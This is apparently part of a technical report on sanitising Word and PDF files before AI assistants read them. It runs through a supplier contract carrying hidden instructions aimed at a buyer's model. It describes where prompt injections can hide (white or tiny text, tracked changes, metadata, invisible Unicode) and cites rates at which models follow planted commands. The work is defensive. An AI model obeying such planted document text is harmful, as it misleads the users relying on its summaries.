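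The specification defines what the budget cell displays. According to Microsoft's documentation, a comma at the end of a number format divides the displayed value by 1,000, so 12000 appears as 12. A program that applies the format to the stored value gets the figure the manager sees.

This makes the extracted text match the page, but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. If a heading above the column reads "in thousands", the budget is actually a million dollars, and the model needs both the heading and the number to interpret it. Displayed values may also be rounded, so a model adding up a column would do better with the stored values. A rebuild could include both values, labeled so that the model doesn't confuse them.

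Formulas are harder because an Excel cell can store a formula together with the result of an earlier calculation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Excel recalculates the formula when the file opens and shows 57,299, while the stored result is 92,874. All eight spreadsheet tools in their test returned the stored result, including LibreOffice, a full office suite. The specification gives the formula and the stored result distinct roles, but a rebuild has to recalculate the formula to get the value the reader sees. Applying the correct number format to 92,874 would still leave the wrong value. If a formula uses today's date, the displayed value can change from day to day.

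Under the specification, a footer counts as visible only if the document's body refers to it. A .docx file can contain a footer part that the body never refers to, perhaps left over from an earlier edit. Word does not display it, and Prism treats it as invisible. The tool therefore has to follow the references from the body to decide which footers to keep. Keeping every footer would give the model text that the manager never saw, while deleting them all would remove the contract's price limit.

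Whether white text on a coloured page is visible is also largely settled, but the answer depends on several parts of the file. The document specifies a page colour, but according to Microsoft's *DocumentBackground Class*, a colour from the document's theme overrides it. Microsoft's *DisplayBackgroundShape Class* adds that print layout shows the page colour only if a separate setting is present. Without that setting, white words on a page specified as turquoise are invisible against a white page. A tool that compared the text colour only with the specified page colour would keep them.

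The reader's settings can also change what is visible. Microsoft's *View.DisplayBackgrounds property (Word)* describes an option that turns off background colours and images in print layout. Settling on the default view resolves this, but a picture behind the text is harder to handle. Whether white words are legible depends on which part of the picture is behind them, and checking that requires rendering the document.

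### Cases that it leaves open

The specification gives speaker notes their own part of the file, but that does not determine whether they count as visible. Li labels them invisible because a slide show's audience does not see them. Liu and colleagues leave them out of their catalogue because Office presents them in a dedicated notes area. How CDR should treat them is a policy decision, because someone who wants a summary of what the audience saw does not need the notes, while a presenter preparing a talk does. Keeping the notes under a clear label would serve both better than mixing them into the slide text.

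Whether alternative text counts as visible depends on the reader. Screen readers read it aloud to blind people, but sighted people normally see only the image. In the test by Liu and colleagues, only pandoc and markitdown returned the alternative text of drawings in Word files.

Removing alternative text can also make the result less complete. Many AI products pass only the text of a Word file to the model, so where the manager sees a chart of rising costs, the model gets at most the chart's description. The supplier wrote that description, so keeping it means trusting the supplier. The only way to know whether it is accurate is to compare it with the image.

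The specification does not define a reading order for slides. PowerPoint stores each text box with its coordinates, and the order of the boxes in the file only controls which one it draws on top. Li tested five extractors on a slide with boxes A and B in the upper row and C and D in the lower row. The right-hand box in each row sat slightly higher than the left. Only Docling returned A, B, C, D. python-pptx and Apache Tika followed the file order and returned C, A, D, B. markitdown and unstructured sorted the boxes by exact vertical position and returned B, A, D, C.

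Such errors can reverse the meaning of a clause. In another of Li's slides, three boxes in a row read "Contractor indemnifies Client", and extractors that use either of those rules return "Client indemnifies Contractor". The output contains every visible word and no hidden one, so neither a search for hidden text nor a count of missing words would find the error. Grouping boxes into rows gives the right order here and on most simple slides. On a slide with two columns, people may disagree about whether to read across or down, so a tool should preserve the layout or flag the slide instead of inventing an order.

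Two applications can also display the same file differently. In Li's example, a Word paragraph reads "the contract is valid", and a floating text box contains the word "not". If the application places the box between "is" and "valid", the reader sees the opposite statement. The file contains the box and its anchor point, but the box's final position depends on the application's layout. Prism reports such a passage as ambiguous.

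Some differences arise because a file can hold two versions of the same content, one for applications that support a certain feature and a fallback for those that do not. Under the specification's rule, the version shown depends on what the application supports. As Li describes it, Prism always keeps the version for the feature and discards the fallback, which works if the reader's application supports the feature. Liu and colleagues include a Word file that requires a feature Office does not support, so Office shows the fallback. Prism's rule would discard that displayed text and keep the version Office does not show.

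An application may depart from the standard even where the rule is clear. docx4java's *webHidden (Web Hidden Text)*, a copy of part of the standard, describes a property that hides text in web page view but should not affect normal pages. Microsoft's *2.1.103 Part 4 Section 2.3.2.42, webHidden (Web Hidden Text)* records that Word ignores this property if it comes from a character style. In that case, a tool that followed the standard would remove text that Word still shows in web page view.

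An organisation whose staff all use Word can reasonably define visible content as what the current version of Word displays by default. It can then test its CDR tool against Word and correct the tool's rules where the two differ. Where staff use several applications, the organisation can keep the content that all of them show and send the rest to a person, who should see both versions before anyone relies on a summary.

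## Flattening PDFs and reading them back from page images

Suppose the supplier exports the agreement from Word and sends it as a PDF. The export turns the footer with the price limit into ordinary text on each page, so an extractor no longer has to find it in a separate part of the file. But the white-on-white instruction is still stored as white characters. The buyer's security team decides to "flatten" every incoming PDF. In PDF software, "flattening" can mean any of three operations, and only one reliably removes the instruction.

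### Three operations with one name

In PDF editors, flattening usually means merging annotations, form fields and layers into the page as they currently appear, so that a reader can no longer edit them or switch them on and off. Merging adds drawing commands to the page but leaves the existing ones alone, so the instruction in white text stays where it was. Text in a switched-off layer may disappear if the tool discards such layers.

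Merging can even make the extracted text worse, because tools often add the new commands after all the existing ones. On a completed form, an extractor that follows the file's order may then return all the printed labels before any of the answers.

The second operation is writing a new PDF, by re-saving or printing. Re-saving normally copies the page content unchanged, although it can drop leftovers such as earlier versions of an edited page. Printing to PDF changes more, because the viewer carries out the drawing commands and a print driver records the result as new commands in a new file. Scripts are lost because they draw nothing. But most drivers record text as text, including white text, to keep it sharp and searchable, so the instruction will usually survive printing too.

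Rasterising turns each page into a grid of pixels and discards everything else, as Dangerzone does. An instruction written in white letters on a white page leaves no trace in the pixels, so it is removed. This only works if the tool discards the original text. If the tool lays a picture of the page over the old text instead, the file looks the same, but an AI system can still extract the hidden instruction.

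A quick check is to select all the text in the flattened file, copy it and paste it into a text editor. If the white sentence appears, the tool has not rasterised the page. An empty result is weaker evidence that it has, because copying uses the viewer's text extractor, and extractors vary widely.

### Twenty-five gaps in four families

Liu and Ming tested how differently open-source PDF engines interpret the same files. They started from machine-readable tables of the objects that the PDF format allows, and used a language model to suggest where two programs might interpret a file differently. They turned the suggestions into 532 groups of test files. The engines disagreed on 154 groups, and 72 of those involved the extracted text. After combining groups that shared a cause and keeping only stable cases, Liu and Ming were left with 25 gaps between the drawn page and the extracted text. The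 list is incomplete, and they do not claim otherwise.

The gaps fall into four families:

- Semantic overrides (3 gaps): the page shows one text while the file declares another for extraction. One gap uses the font's table of codes and characters. The other two use replacement text, attached to a whole passage or to single characters.
- Hidden text (11 gaps): the file contains text that a reader cannot see because it is, for example, white, transparent, off the page, covered by another object or squashed to no height.
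- Reading-order splits (3 gaps): every word is visible, but the file stores the words in a different order from the one a person would read.
- Font-decoding splits (8 gaps): the font lacks information that identifies its characters. Viewers still draw the right shapes, but extractors have to guess and may return scrambled letters, Chinese characters instead of English ones, or nothing.

A filter for hidden text can therefore help with only 11 of the 25 gaps.

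Liu and Ming then ran one test file for each gap through 16 processing stacks. Ten were programs that both draw pages and extract text, such as Adobe Acrobat, and six were pipelines that only supply text. They compared each program's text with its own drawing of the page, so differences between viewers cannot explain the mismatches. Every gap produced a mismatch in at least one stack. Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, 9 out of 25, while Pdfium, Chrome's PDF engine, had 22. The six pipelines had between 10 and 20.

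The results also varied within families. All six pipelines returned the false text from the font's character table, but none returned the replacement text, because they ignore that feature. All ten programs returned fully transparent text, but only three returned text placed below the edge of the page. An extractor that skips one kind of hidden text may therefore still return others.

Font-decoding problems are common in harmless files. Liu and Ming scanned 4,722 academic papers and found these problems in 6.8% of them, and hidden text in only 0.11%. They checked 30 of the font problems by hand. All were harmless, and most came from papers written in the TeX typesetting system. Reading pages from images would therefore help with some ordinary papers whose text comes out garbled, as well as with attacks.

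### What each operation does to the four families

Liu and Ming tested extractors but not flattening tools, so the table below is inferred from where each mechanism stores its text. Buyers should check it against the tool they are considering. Re-saving a PDF without printing it leaves all four families mostly unchanged.

| Family | Merging | Printing to a new PDF | Rasterising |
|---|---|---|---|
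| Semantic overrides | Survive | Replacement text usually disappears; a false character table may survive | Removed |
| Hidden text | Survives, except perhaps in switched-off layers | White, covered and tiny text usually survives; text that the viewer never draws may disappear | Removed, unless it leaves readable pixels |
| Reading-order splits | Survive, and merged form fields can add new ones | Usually survive | The file's order disappears, and software has to infer an order from the layout |
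| Font-decoding splits | Survive | The driver may fix the fault, copy it or add a new one | Removed, though software may misread the shapes |

Only rasterising deals with all four, and it doesn't have to recognise any of them. Hidden text and reading order still need some care.

Rasterising a PDF discards its stored text order, which an attacker could have manipulated, but the software that reads the page images then has to work out the correct order. On a simple page, it will probably choose the same order as a person.

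### Reading the words back

A rasterised page has no text layer, so optical character recognition (OCR) or a vision model has to read it. OCR engines return the text and its position on the page, while a vision model can also answer questions about the page directly.

Both make mistakes that a text extractor would not make on an honest file. A page of 3,000 characters read at 99.9% accuracy has three wrong characters on average, and one of them could be the digit in the 3% price limit. Pages rendered straight from a PDF are sharp, which makes them easier to read than faxes and phone photos. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, tested photographed and filmed text such as food packaging and books, and found that Google's OCR service did nearly as well as a specialised vision model on sharp frames. Across all frames, including the blurred ones, the open-source engine Tesseract scored 0.16 for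 matching words, where 1 is perfect, and the specialised model scored 0.73.

Vision models do better on blurred text partly because they use the surrounding words to guess unclear ones. This guessing is risky in a contract, though it helps with text such as a shampoo label. Before its extra training, the smaller of the two models that Tang and Shin adapted inserted 1.83 words that were not in the image for every word that was. Crisp pages should produce far fewer invented words, but readers are less likely to notice them than OCR errors, because a guess from context is likely to make sense, while a word misread by OCR often becomes a non-word.

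Answering questions from images can also be harder than answering from text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave six models the same documents as text and as page images. On ordinary questions, the models were 93% to 102% as accurate with images as with text. When the answer combined two passages, four of the six lost little or no accuracy, but GPT-5-nano kept 89% and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B only 62%. Questions about contracts often require combining passages, since one clause states a rule and another the exception, so a buyer should test its own model on such questions.

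This method also takes much more computing, as Li's hundredfold estimate suggests. Liu and Ming timed a conventional pipeline, which used one program to draw the pages and Tesseract to read them, at more than 20 seconds per academic paper. At that rate, processing 10,000 papers one at a time would take over 55 hours.

If the model reads the image itself, its input also grows. Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out in *Know When to Zoom* how several services convert images into tokens. Under those services' rules, one A4 page at 300 dots per inch (dpi) becomes about 1,100 tokens on Gemini's default setting, 4,750 on recent Claude models, and 10,300 on the default setting of the two OpenAI models they tested. The text of a 500-word page would be around 700 tokens.

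### Giving the model a picture or a transcript

A gateway that rasterises pages can pass on the images, or run OCR on them and pass on the text. A transcript often improves accuracy. According to *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered 64% of questions correctly from an image with characters 15 pixels high, but 79% when it worked from its own transcript of the same image. It could answer all the questions from the original text, so the errors came from reading the image or using what it had read.

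An OCR transcript is less secure than the page image it was made from. Rasterising a page does not remove visible instructions, but models tend to follow them less often in an image than in text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposed turning untrusted text into images for this reason. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested what happens when OCR turns an image back into text. They planted harmless commands in documents, such as a request to add a marker to the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B carried out 71% of the commands when given the original text, 42% when given an OCR transcript and 1% when given the page image.

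However, that protection is too uneven to rely on. When the planted command was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, the same model followed it in 78% of the page images. In a follow-up test, larger type and higher resolution each raised the rate at which the model followed planted commands by more than 25 percentage points. Settings that make a page easier to read also make the model more likely to follow instructions planted in it, and the coarsest setting made ordinary answers less accurate. A buyer should choose between images and transcripts mainly on accuracy and cost, and treat any reduction in followed commands as a bonus.

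### How small can text be and still survive?

Rasterising removes white text on a white page because it leaves no marks. Tiny text does leave marks, and whether a model can read them depends on the resolution. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so:

`font size in pixels = font size in points × dpi ÷ 72`

The font size covers the whole height of a line of type. Capital letters take up about 70% of it in common typefaces.

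| Font size | Height at 150 dpi | Capitals at 150 dpi | Height at 300 dpi | Capitals at 300 dpi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.1 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 4.2 pixels | 2.9 pixels |
| 4 points | 8.3 pixels | 5.8 pixels | 16.7 pixels | 11.7 pixels |
| 12 points | 25 pixels | 17.5 pixels | 50 pixels | 35 pixels |

Three studies found similar limits on how small text can be before models struggle to read it. Vohra and Xu showed seven models random five-character codes. On the smallest image, every model could read codes with capitals of 6 pixels or less at least half the time. Tang and Shin found that most commercial models read at least 90% of characters correctly at about 5 pixels, but GPT-6 Astra read only 27% at 4 pixels. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that models began to act reliably on text in images at a font size of 8 to 10 pixels, or capitals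 of roughly 6 to 7 pixels.

One-point text is therefore illegible at 150 dpi and almost certainly at 300 dpi too. Four-point text is borderline legible at 150 dpi and easy to read at 300.

An instruction in four-point type could be unreadable to the manager but clear to the model, without any trick in the file's structure. On a monitor with 96 pixels per inch and the page at actual size, four-point capitals are less than 4 pixels high and look like a grey smudge. At 300 dpi, the model receives three times as much detail in each direction.

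Lowering the resolution to match the manager's screen would close this gap but make the rest of the document harder to read. At 96 dpi, the capitals of an eight-point footer are 7.5 pixels high. *VLMs Read Aloud* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only 49% of text with characters 9 pixels high, against 86% at 15 pixels. The buyer's model would then be unable to read the price limit that the extractor skipped. It would be better to render at a higher resolution and use the positions that OCR returns to flag any line below a chosen height.

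The service may also shrink the image before the model receives it. Recent Claude models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens. Under these limits, an A4 page at 300 dpi shrinks to about 197 dpi, where four-point capitals are still 7 to 8 pixels high. One-point capitals would be legible in the gateway's image at 600 dpi, but not after it is shrunk for Claude. The OpenAI models that Vohra and Xu tested keep images at full size by default but reject those above a size limit, which an A4 page at 600 dpi would exceed.

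Shrinking by the service is not a dependable defence, though, because applications increasingly cut images into tiles or zoom in on a region so that the model can see small details. In Vohra and Xu's tests on large photos, tiling raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini by 11 to 15 percentage points. Tiling would also make tiny planted text readable again.

Their photo tests also show how models respond when legitimate fine print is lost. Claude and Gemini each said about half the time that they could not tell what a lost detail was. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer to 43% to 48% of all questions about lost details, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. A buyer may therefore be given an invented price when the real one is too small to read.

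### Near-white text

Text that is almost white is a harder problem than tiny text because changing the resolution does not change its brightness. In an ordinary image, each pixel's brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. Letters with a brightness of 250 on a white page differ from the background by 2%. A person would see a blank space, but the letters are still in the pixels, and a program can make them black by darkening every pixel below 253.

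OCR engines could do this by accident, since many convert a page to pure black and white before they read it. A cut-off halfway between black and white erases the faint letters, but one that adjusts to each region of the page may bring them out. Saving the page image in a lossless format such as PNG preserves the 2% difference exactly, while JPEG compression may blur it away.

It is less clear how well current vision models read such faint text. Balakrishnan and colleagues halved the contrast of text in images and found little change in how often four models acted on it. But a person can easily read text at half contrast, so the result does not show how models respond to text at 2% contrast.

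The gateway can remove the uncertainty by turning every nearly white pixel white before anything reads the page. This simple rule requires no knowledge of the attack, but it also erases very pale legitimate content, such as light table shading or a faint "DRAFT" watermark, which could matter a great deal in a contract. It doesn't remove dark grey text on black, or text that nearly matches a photograph behind it.

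### When a person and a model read the same image differently

Rasterising gives the manager and the model the same pixels, but they may still read different words. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) examines images in which one text lies on top of another. People can tell the two texts apart, but vision models read only one. The paper also describes a typeface designed to have this effect, in which sharp outlines form a decoy for the model and shading forms the message for people.

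The file's structure is sound in such a case, and rebuilding the file would not remove the overlapping text. But a contract with two overlapping texts would look odd to the manager, while one with a blank space would not. The greater danger is probably in images that nobody inspects closely, such as logos and screenshots.

Asking the model to report suspicious text is a weak safeguard, because it may transcribe tiny text without noticing its size. According to *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did no better than random guessing at judging font size when the page image was a quarter of its original scale, though they still identified colours more than 97% of the time.

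### Scanned documents with an invisible text layer

Removing invisible text from a scanned document often removes the only text it has. A scanner produces a picture of each page, and OCR software places the recognised words over the picture so that people can search and copy them. The software usually writes these words in the text mode that draws nothing, so that they don't cover the picture. Liu and Ming list this mode as one of their 11 hidden-text gaps.

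If the buyer's tool deletes all invisible text, it will strip the searchable text from legitimate scans, and an AI system that relies on text extraction would receive an empty document. If the tool keeps all invisible text, a supplier can scan the contract and add an invisible sentence that is not in the scanned image.

The simplest solution is to discard the old text layer and run OCR on the page images again, so that the new text comes from what the manager can see. This takes time, and it can reduce quality if the old layer was better than what the buyer's software can produce. For example, an archive may have had people correct the text of its old letters by hand.

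Where the old text layer is worth keeping, the tool can check it against the new OCR by comparing each word with the same place in the page image. No word should sit over blank paper, and any word over ink should roughly match the new reading. Some tolerance is necessary because both readings contain errors, but it also lets an attacker change a single digit. Names can differ by a letter, but numbers, dates and the word "not" should match exactly, and a person should look at any that don't.

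The same issue affects the gateway's own output. If the gateway rasterises a contract and then makes the new PDF searchable, the pages become pictures with an invisible text layer. A later filter that deletes invisible text would remove all of the file's text. An organisation that runs several tools in sequence has to decide which one produces the final text and make sure the others don't change it.

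### What rasterising destroys

Much of what rasterising removes is harmless structure that someone uses:

- Tags for screen readers. A well-made PDF labels headings, lists, table cells and the reading order, and describes its images. Without the labels, a blind reader has a picture, and OCR restores the words but not the structure.
- Links. The words "see the data protection schedule" remain, but the address behind them is gone, along with bookmarks and attached files.
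- Form values. The page still shows what someone typed, but software can no longer read the value from a named field. If a long answer extends beyond its box, the hidden part is lost for good.
- Exact characters in tables. A part number with a zero may come back with the letter O, and a faint minus sign or decimal point may disappear. OCR can also put a figure in the wrong column. In running text, the context often exposes such errors, whereas a wrong account number looks as plausible as the right one.
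- Digital signatures. A signature covers the bytes of the original file, so it can't vouch for a new one. The picture of a signature may remain on the page and look official, although nobody can verify it.

Rasterising also destroys evidence by removing the PDF structure that some detectors inspect, and *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a detector working only from OCR may miss content hidden in the original's objects. The structural inspection and the signature check therefore have to come before the conversion. Merging and printing also break signatures, so a buyer who chooses one of the milder operations to preserve more of the contract still has to verify the signature first and keep the signed original.

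## Tracked changes, comments and metadata: accepting, rejecting or stripping

Rasterising a PDF of a contract preserves only one version of the text, but a Word draft under negotiation can contain the wording before and after a supplier's changes, as well as a lawyer's objections. How a CDR tool rebuilds the draft determines which of these the model will read.

### How Word stores changes, comments and hidden text

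Suppose the liability clause originally read: "The Supplier is liable for losses, including losses caused by subcontractors, up to €2 million." Besides deleting the words about subcontractors, the supplier has inserted "direct" before "losses", which would exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Word keeps both changes inside the paragraph. In simplified form, the file contains:

```
<r><t>The Supplier is liable for </t></r>
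<ins author="Supplier" date="2026-09-14">
  <r><t>direct </t></r>
</ins>
<r><t>losses</t></r>
<del author="Supplier" date="2026-09-14">
  <r><delText>, including losses caused by subcontractors,</delText></r>
</del>
<r><t> up to €2 million.</t></r>
```

The `ins` element wraps ordinary text, while `del` wraps a separate type, `delText`, so that software can tell deleted text from the current wording. Word also tracks formatting. In an example from the standard that docx4java reproduces, making text bold adds an `rPrChange` element that holds the earlier formatting. Switching off Track Changes does not clear these records, and Microsoft's *Accept tracked changes* warns that old suggestions may still be in the file.

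Li lists tracked insertions among the visible content that Word extractors drop. If an extractor skips both `ins` and `del` in this paragraph, it returns "The Supplier is liable for losses up to €2 million", a clause that neither side has proposed.

Markers in the body show where the commented passage starts and ends, and a number links them to the comment's text in the comments part. Newer versions of Word store replies and the "resolved" status in further parts. A tool that deletes comments has to remove the markers too, or the rebuilt file will refer to comments that no longer exist. Like the body, a comment consists of paragraphs and runs, so it can also contain hidden text.

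Text marked as hidden is simpler. The property usually has no author or date, and Word offers nothing to accept or reject.

### What the manager sees

Word has four views of tracked changes, which Microsoft's *Track changes in Word* describes. In the contract they give the manager three different impressions of the clause:

- All Markup shows "direct" underlined and the words about subcontractors struck through.
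- Simple Markup shows "The Supplier is liable for direct losses up to €2 million", with a red line in the margin.
- No Markup shows the same words without the red line.
- Original shows the clause as it stood before the changes, also without any sign that changes are pending.

The clearest official statement about Word's default view is in *Comments and Revisions in Word 2013*, where Bailor, who managed Word's revision features, introduced Simple Markup as that version's new default. It was meant to keep a document clean for reading while marking where the changes are, and clicking the red line reveals them. Microsoft's current help page lists the four views without naming a default, so a buyer should check what its own computers show. Simple Markup reached Word for the web in 2022, according to *Simple Markup view in Word for the web* (Chua, 2022).

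People do miss changes in Word's Simple Markup view. An editor complained on Microsoft's support forum that recipients were overlooking edits because Word showed them Simple Markup, even though the editor had saved the file in All Markup (Anonymous, 2016, *How to Change "Simple Markup" Default to "All Markup" in Reviewing/Track Changes*).

A CDR tool cannot reliably tell from the file which view a reader would see, either. The standard has a setting that controls which annotations an application displays, and docx4java's *revisionView (Visibility of Annotation Types)* gives an example that hides insertions, deletions and comments. If the setting is absent, all annotations should be visible. But Microsoft says that types of markup a user has hidden reappear whenever someone opens the document. The tool's designer therefore has to choose a view and test it in Word.

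In Simple Markup, the manager reads the same words as in a copy with every change accepted. The accepted copy lacks only the red line, which is the manager's one warning that the wording is not final.

### The clause under each treatment

| Treatment | Liability clause in the rebuilt file |
|---|---|
| Accept all changes | The Supplier is liable for direct losses up to €2 million. |
| Reject all changes | The Supplier is liable for losses, including losses caused by subcontractors, up to €2 million. |
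| Strip comments only | Both versions remain, and the model's text depends on the extractor. The lawyer's objection is gone. |
| Keep everything with labels | The Supplier is liable for [Supplier proposes adding: direct] losses [Supplier proposes deleting: , including losses caused by subcontractors,] up to €2 million. [Comment, buyer's lawyer: We do not accept this deletion.] |

Writing software to accept changes takes more work than the table suggests. White (2009), in *Accepting Revisions in Open XML Word-Processing Documents*, divides the job into removing some elements and collapsing others. For the contract, the program removes the `del` element and everything in it. It collapses the `ins` element by moving its contents up a level and discarding the wrapper. White also has to handle deleted paragraphs, table rows and table cells, merged cells, and moved passages. A script that handled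 only insertions and deletions could leave a moved clause in both its old and new positions.

The treatments also differ in what they do to a planted instruction:

| Treatment | In an insertion | In a deletion | In a comment | In white text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all changes | Becomes ordinary text | Removed | Survives | Survives |
| Reject all changes | Removed | Becomes ordinary text | Survives | Survives |
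| Strip comments only | Survives as a pending insertion | Survives as a pending deletion | Removed | Survives |
| Keep everything with labels | Survives with a label | Survives with a label | Survives with a label | Survives, without a label unless the tool checks visibility |

White text survives all four because accepting or rejecting revisions only picks a version of the text, without checking whether the words in it are visible. Text marked as hidden stays in the accepted copy for the same reason.

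For a manager who uses Simple Markup, rejecting changes is riskier than accepting them because it turns deleted text the manager can't see in that view into ordinary contract wording. Accepting changes also turns inserted text into ordinary wording, but the manager could already see that text unless its formatting hid it.

The tool has to check for hidden text in the version it is about to write, because accepting or rejecting tracked formatting can change which text is visible. Suppose a sentence was once marked as hidden and someone has made it visible as a tracked change. The manager sees it, but rejecting all changes restores the old formatting and hides it again. A tool that checked visibility before rejecting the changes would pass the sentence as visible and then write a file in which it is hidden.

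### Can software accept a change that nobody has agreed to?

Accepting all tracked changes suits a finished report better than a draft under negotiation. If the manager asks about liability, the assistant will rely on the accepted text and answer that the supplier covers direct losses up to €2 million. But the buyer has not agreed to either change, and its lawyer has objected to one. If the tool also strips comments, nothing in the text will show that the parties disagree, and the assistant's summary will present the supplier's proposal as settled.

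Defenders of automatic acceptance can point out that Word's default view shows the manager the same words, but it also shows the red line, which the manager can click on. They can also say that the gateway accepts the changes only in the model's copy, so the contract itself stays open. This protects the buyer's legal position but not a manager who decides whether to sign after reading only the summary.

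Rejecting every change would avoid giving the supplier's proposals too much weight, but the resulting text is not neutral if both sides have edited the draft. If the buyer's lawyer has inserted a right to terminate on 60 days' notice, rejecting all changes would delete that too. It could also restore wording that both sides gave up two rounds ago.

In *Using XML DOM to Detect Tracked Revisions in an Open XML WordprocessingML*, White recommends that code that does not handle revisions first test whether a document contains any, since an organisation may regard the editing as unfinished until someone has accepted or rejected every change. A document without revisions needs no decision. If there are revisions, a gateway could hold the file for a person to review, but that would stop most drafts in an active negotiation. It could instead pass on the accepted text with a notice saying, for example,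 that the liability clause contains two unresolved changes by the supplier. Like the red line, the notice would show that the clause is unsettled, and it would add only a sentence to the model's input.

Full labels preserve more, which is useful to people. One of Microsoft's example prompts for Copilot in Word is a request to summarise the proposals and open questions in all unresolved changes and comments. An assistant could not do this if a gateway had already accepted the changes and deleted the comments.

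However, labels are only as trustworthy as the names in them. Word records an author for every change and comment, but anyone who edits the file can alter that name. The supplier could attribute a comment to the buyer's own lawyer, or put a whole sentence where the name belongs. A rule that keeps only comments by the buyer's staff would be easy to bypass. The tool could replace names with neutral ones such as "Author 1", or compare the comments with the draft the buyer last sent and mark the new ones.

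Labels are therefore worth the extra length for a contract still under negotiation, but accepted text with a notice is usually enough for a document that nobody is editing any more.

### Document Inspector, the manual precedent

With Document Inspector, Word users can already remove much of this material by hand. According to Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents presentations or workbooks*, the user chooses categories to search, reads the results, and presses Remove All for each category they want to delete. In Word, the categories are:

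- comments, revision marks, document versions and ink annotations
- document properties and personal information, including custom properties, user names, email headers and the template name
- headers, footers and watermarks
- text formatted as hidden
- custom XML data, which programs can store in a document without displaying it
- objects formatted as invisible

A manager who ran the tool on the supplier's contract and removed everything it found would lose the footer with the 3% price limit and the lawyer's comment. This would also remove the false claim of legal approval, but leave the white-on-white instruction. The tool also misses objects underneath other objects. Its Remove All button handles all tracked changes at once, whereas Word's Review tab lets the user accept or reject each one, so the tool is poorly suited to settling a disputed clause.

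Removing tracked changes and footers makes sense for a sender. White observes that tracked changes may reflect internal debates that should not leave the company, and a footer may name a confidential project. But a recipient who wants a faithful summary needs the footer and probably the tracked changes too.

Document Inspector's handling of other Office files shows how removing content can damage a document. In Excel, it can delete hidden rows, columns and worksheets, but Microsoft warns that this may change the results of formulas that use them. It reports some other items, such as macros, embedded files, links to other workbooks and cached pivot table data, without removing them, because removal could stop the workbook from working properly. In PowerPoint, it removes speaker notes but not pictures in them, and it leaves off-slide objects that have animation effects.

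Microsoft recommends running the Document Inspector on a copy, since Undo may not restore the deleted content. Microsoft's *Use the Document Inspector* says that automatic removal is not supported for signed, protected or rights-managed documents, and advises people to inspect a document before signing it. A gateway cannot follow that advice for files that were signed before they reached it.

Developers can add their own modules to Document Inspector. A buyer could write one that searches for white text, but would still have to run it by hand.

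### Metadata inside and outside the file

The false claim of legal approval is in a document property. Word has standard properties such as title, author, subject and keywords, and users can add custom properties with any name and any text. Companies use custom properties for contract numbers, project codes and review status. An extractor that returns metadata may give the model all of this alongside the contract's terms.

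Deleting a document property can change the visible page. Many Word templates link the title on the cover page to a document property. Document Inspector removes such links but converts the last value into ordinary text, so the reader still sees a title. A CDR tool should do the same before it deletes the property. Word can also show the date the file was last saved in a field on the page, and a rebuild that changes the stored date may change the visible one when the field next updates.

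PDFs can hold the same metadata in both a short list of fields and a block of XML known as XMP. If a tool clears only the list, an extractor that reads both will still find the metadata in the XMP block. Images inside the document can carry their own metadata, such as the camera model and where a photo was taken.

The file name is stored outside the file, so rebuilding the file doesn't change it. A supplier could name the contract "Service agreement approved by Legal.docx", and an assistant that gives the model the names of uploaded files would pass that claim on. But the manager can see the name too, so removing it would not bring the model's input closer to what the manager reads. Renaming every attachment "document-1" would also discard version numbers, and users tend to refer to files by name when they ask questions. A sensible compromise is to keep the name, limit its length, and tell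 the model that the sender chose it.

### Does stripping metadata cost anything?

Engineers often treat metadata as the easiest thing to remove. *The Document Is the Attack*, a tianpan.co article for people who build AI systems, recommends stripping it on the first day and calls this "a lossless defense for most applications" because metadata rarely adds to the meaning of the text. The article offers no measurements, but the claim holds for the manager's question. The price and liability terms are on the page, and a summary of them loses nothing when the name of the file's creator is removed.

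Deleting all metadata loses more when the same file is put to other uses. A sensitivity label marks a document as, say, "Confidential", and other software uses the label to control who may open, copy or forward it. Microsoft 365 stores these labels in the file's metadata. If a company deletes all metadata from its own board papers before loading them into a searchable AI archive, the archive can no longer use the files' labels to restrict which staff see them. The loss is smaller for the supplier's contract, because the supplier's labels refer to the supplier's own rules.

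Provenance records are harder to preserve. Content Credentials, the best-known system, attach to an image or document a signed history of how it was made and edited. The signature depends on the exact content, so it no longer matches after a rebuild, even if the tool copies the record into the new file. The gateway has to verify the record before the rebuild and pass on the result separately, as with a digital signature on a contract.

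If the buyer has two undated drafts and asks which is later, the dates stored in the metadata may be the only evidence in the files. Software that rebuilds a file often gives it a new creation date. An assistant may then report the day the gateway processed the contract as the day the supplier wrote it, so it would be safer to leave the date field empty.

The author property is weaker evidence, though files often contain it. Microsoft's *View my privacy options (Office 2010 and Office 2013)* shows that the option to remove personal information on saving was off in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The property may name whoever created the template years ago, and a sender can type any name into it, so it proves little about who wrote a clause. It can still help someone sort an archive.

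A tool can avoid most of these losses without letting in free text. It can keep a date only if it is valid, and a sensitivity label only if it exactly matches one on the organisation's own list, so that neither field can carry an instruction. Titles, keywords, author names and most custom properties can hold any sentence, so the tool should drop them unless somebody has a specific use for them. This takes more configuration than deleting all metadata, but an organisation that never needs dates or labels can still do that instead.

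### Invisible characters

Some hidden text is mixed in with the visible text, as Unicode characters that have no width on the page. A reader cannot see these characters, but an extractor copies them into the model's input. Removing comments, properties and hidden runs leaves them in place.

tianpan.co recommends deleting several of these characters from all incoming text, among them the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner. It also recommends deleting the "tag" characters, an invisible copy of the basic Latin alphabet. In an English contract, this costs nothing and removes a real hiding place.

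In some other languages the joining characters are part of the spelling. Persian uses the non-joiner inside many verb forms to keep two letters apart, and deleting it runs them together. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a joiner, and deleting it breaks the first word's appearance. Readers can often still work out the meaning, but searches for the correct spelling may fail. A tool that reports every such character as suspicious would flag nearly every document in these languages. Many emoji also depend on joiners, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters.

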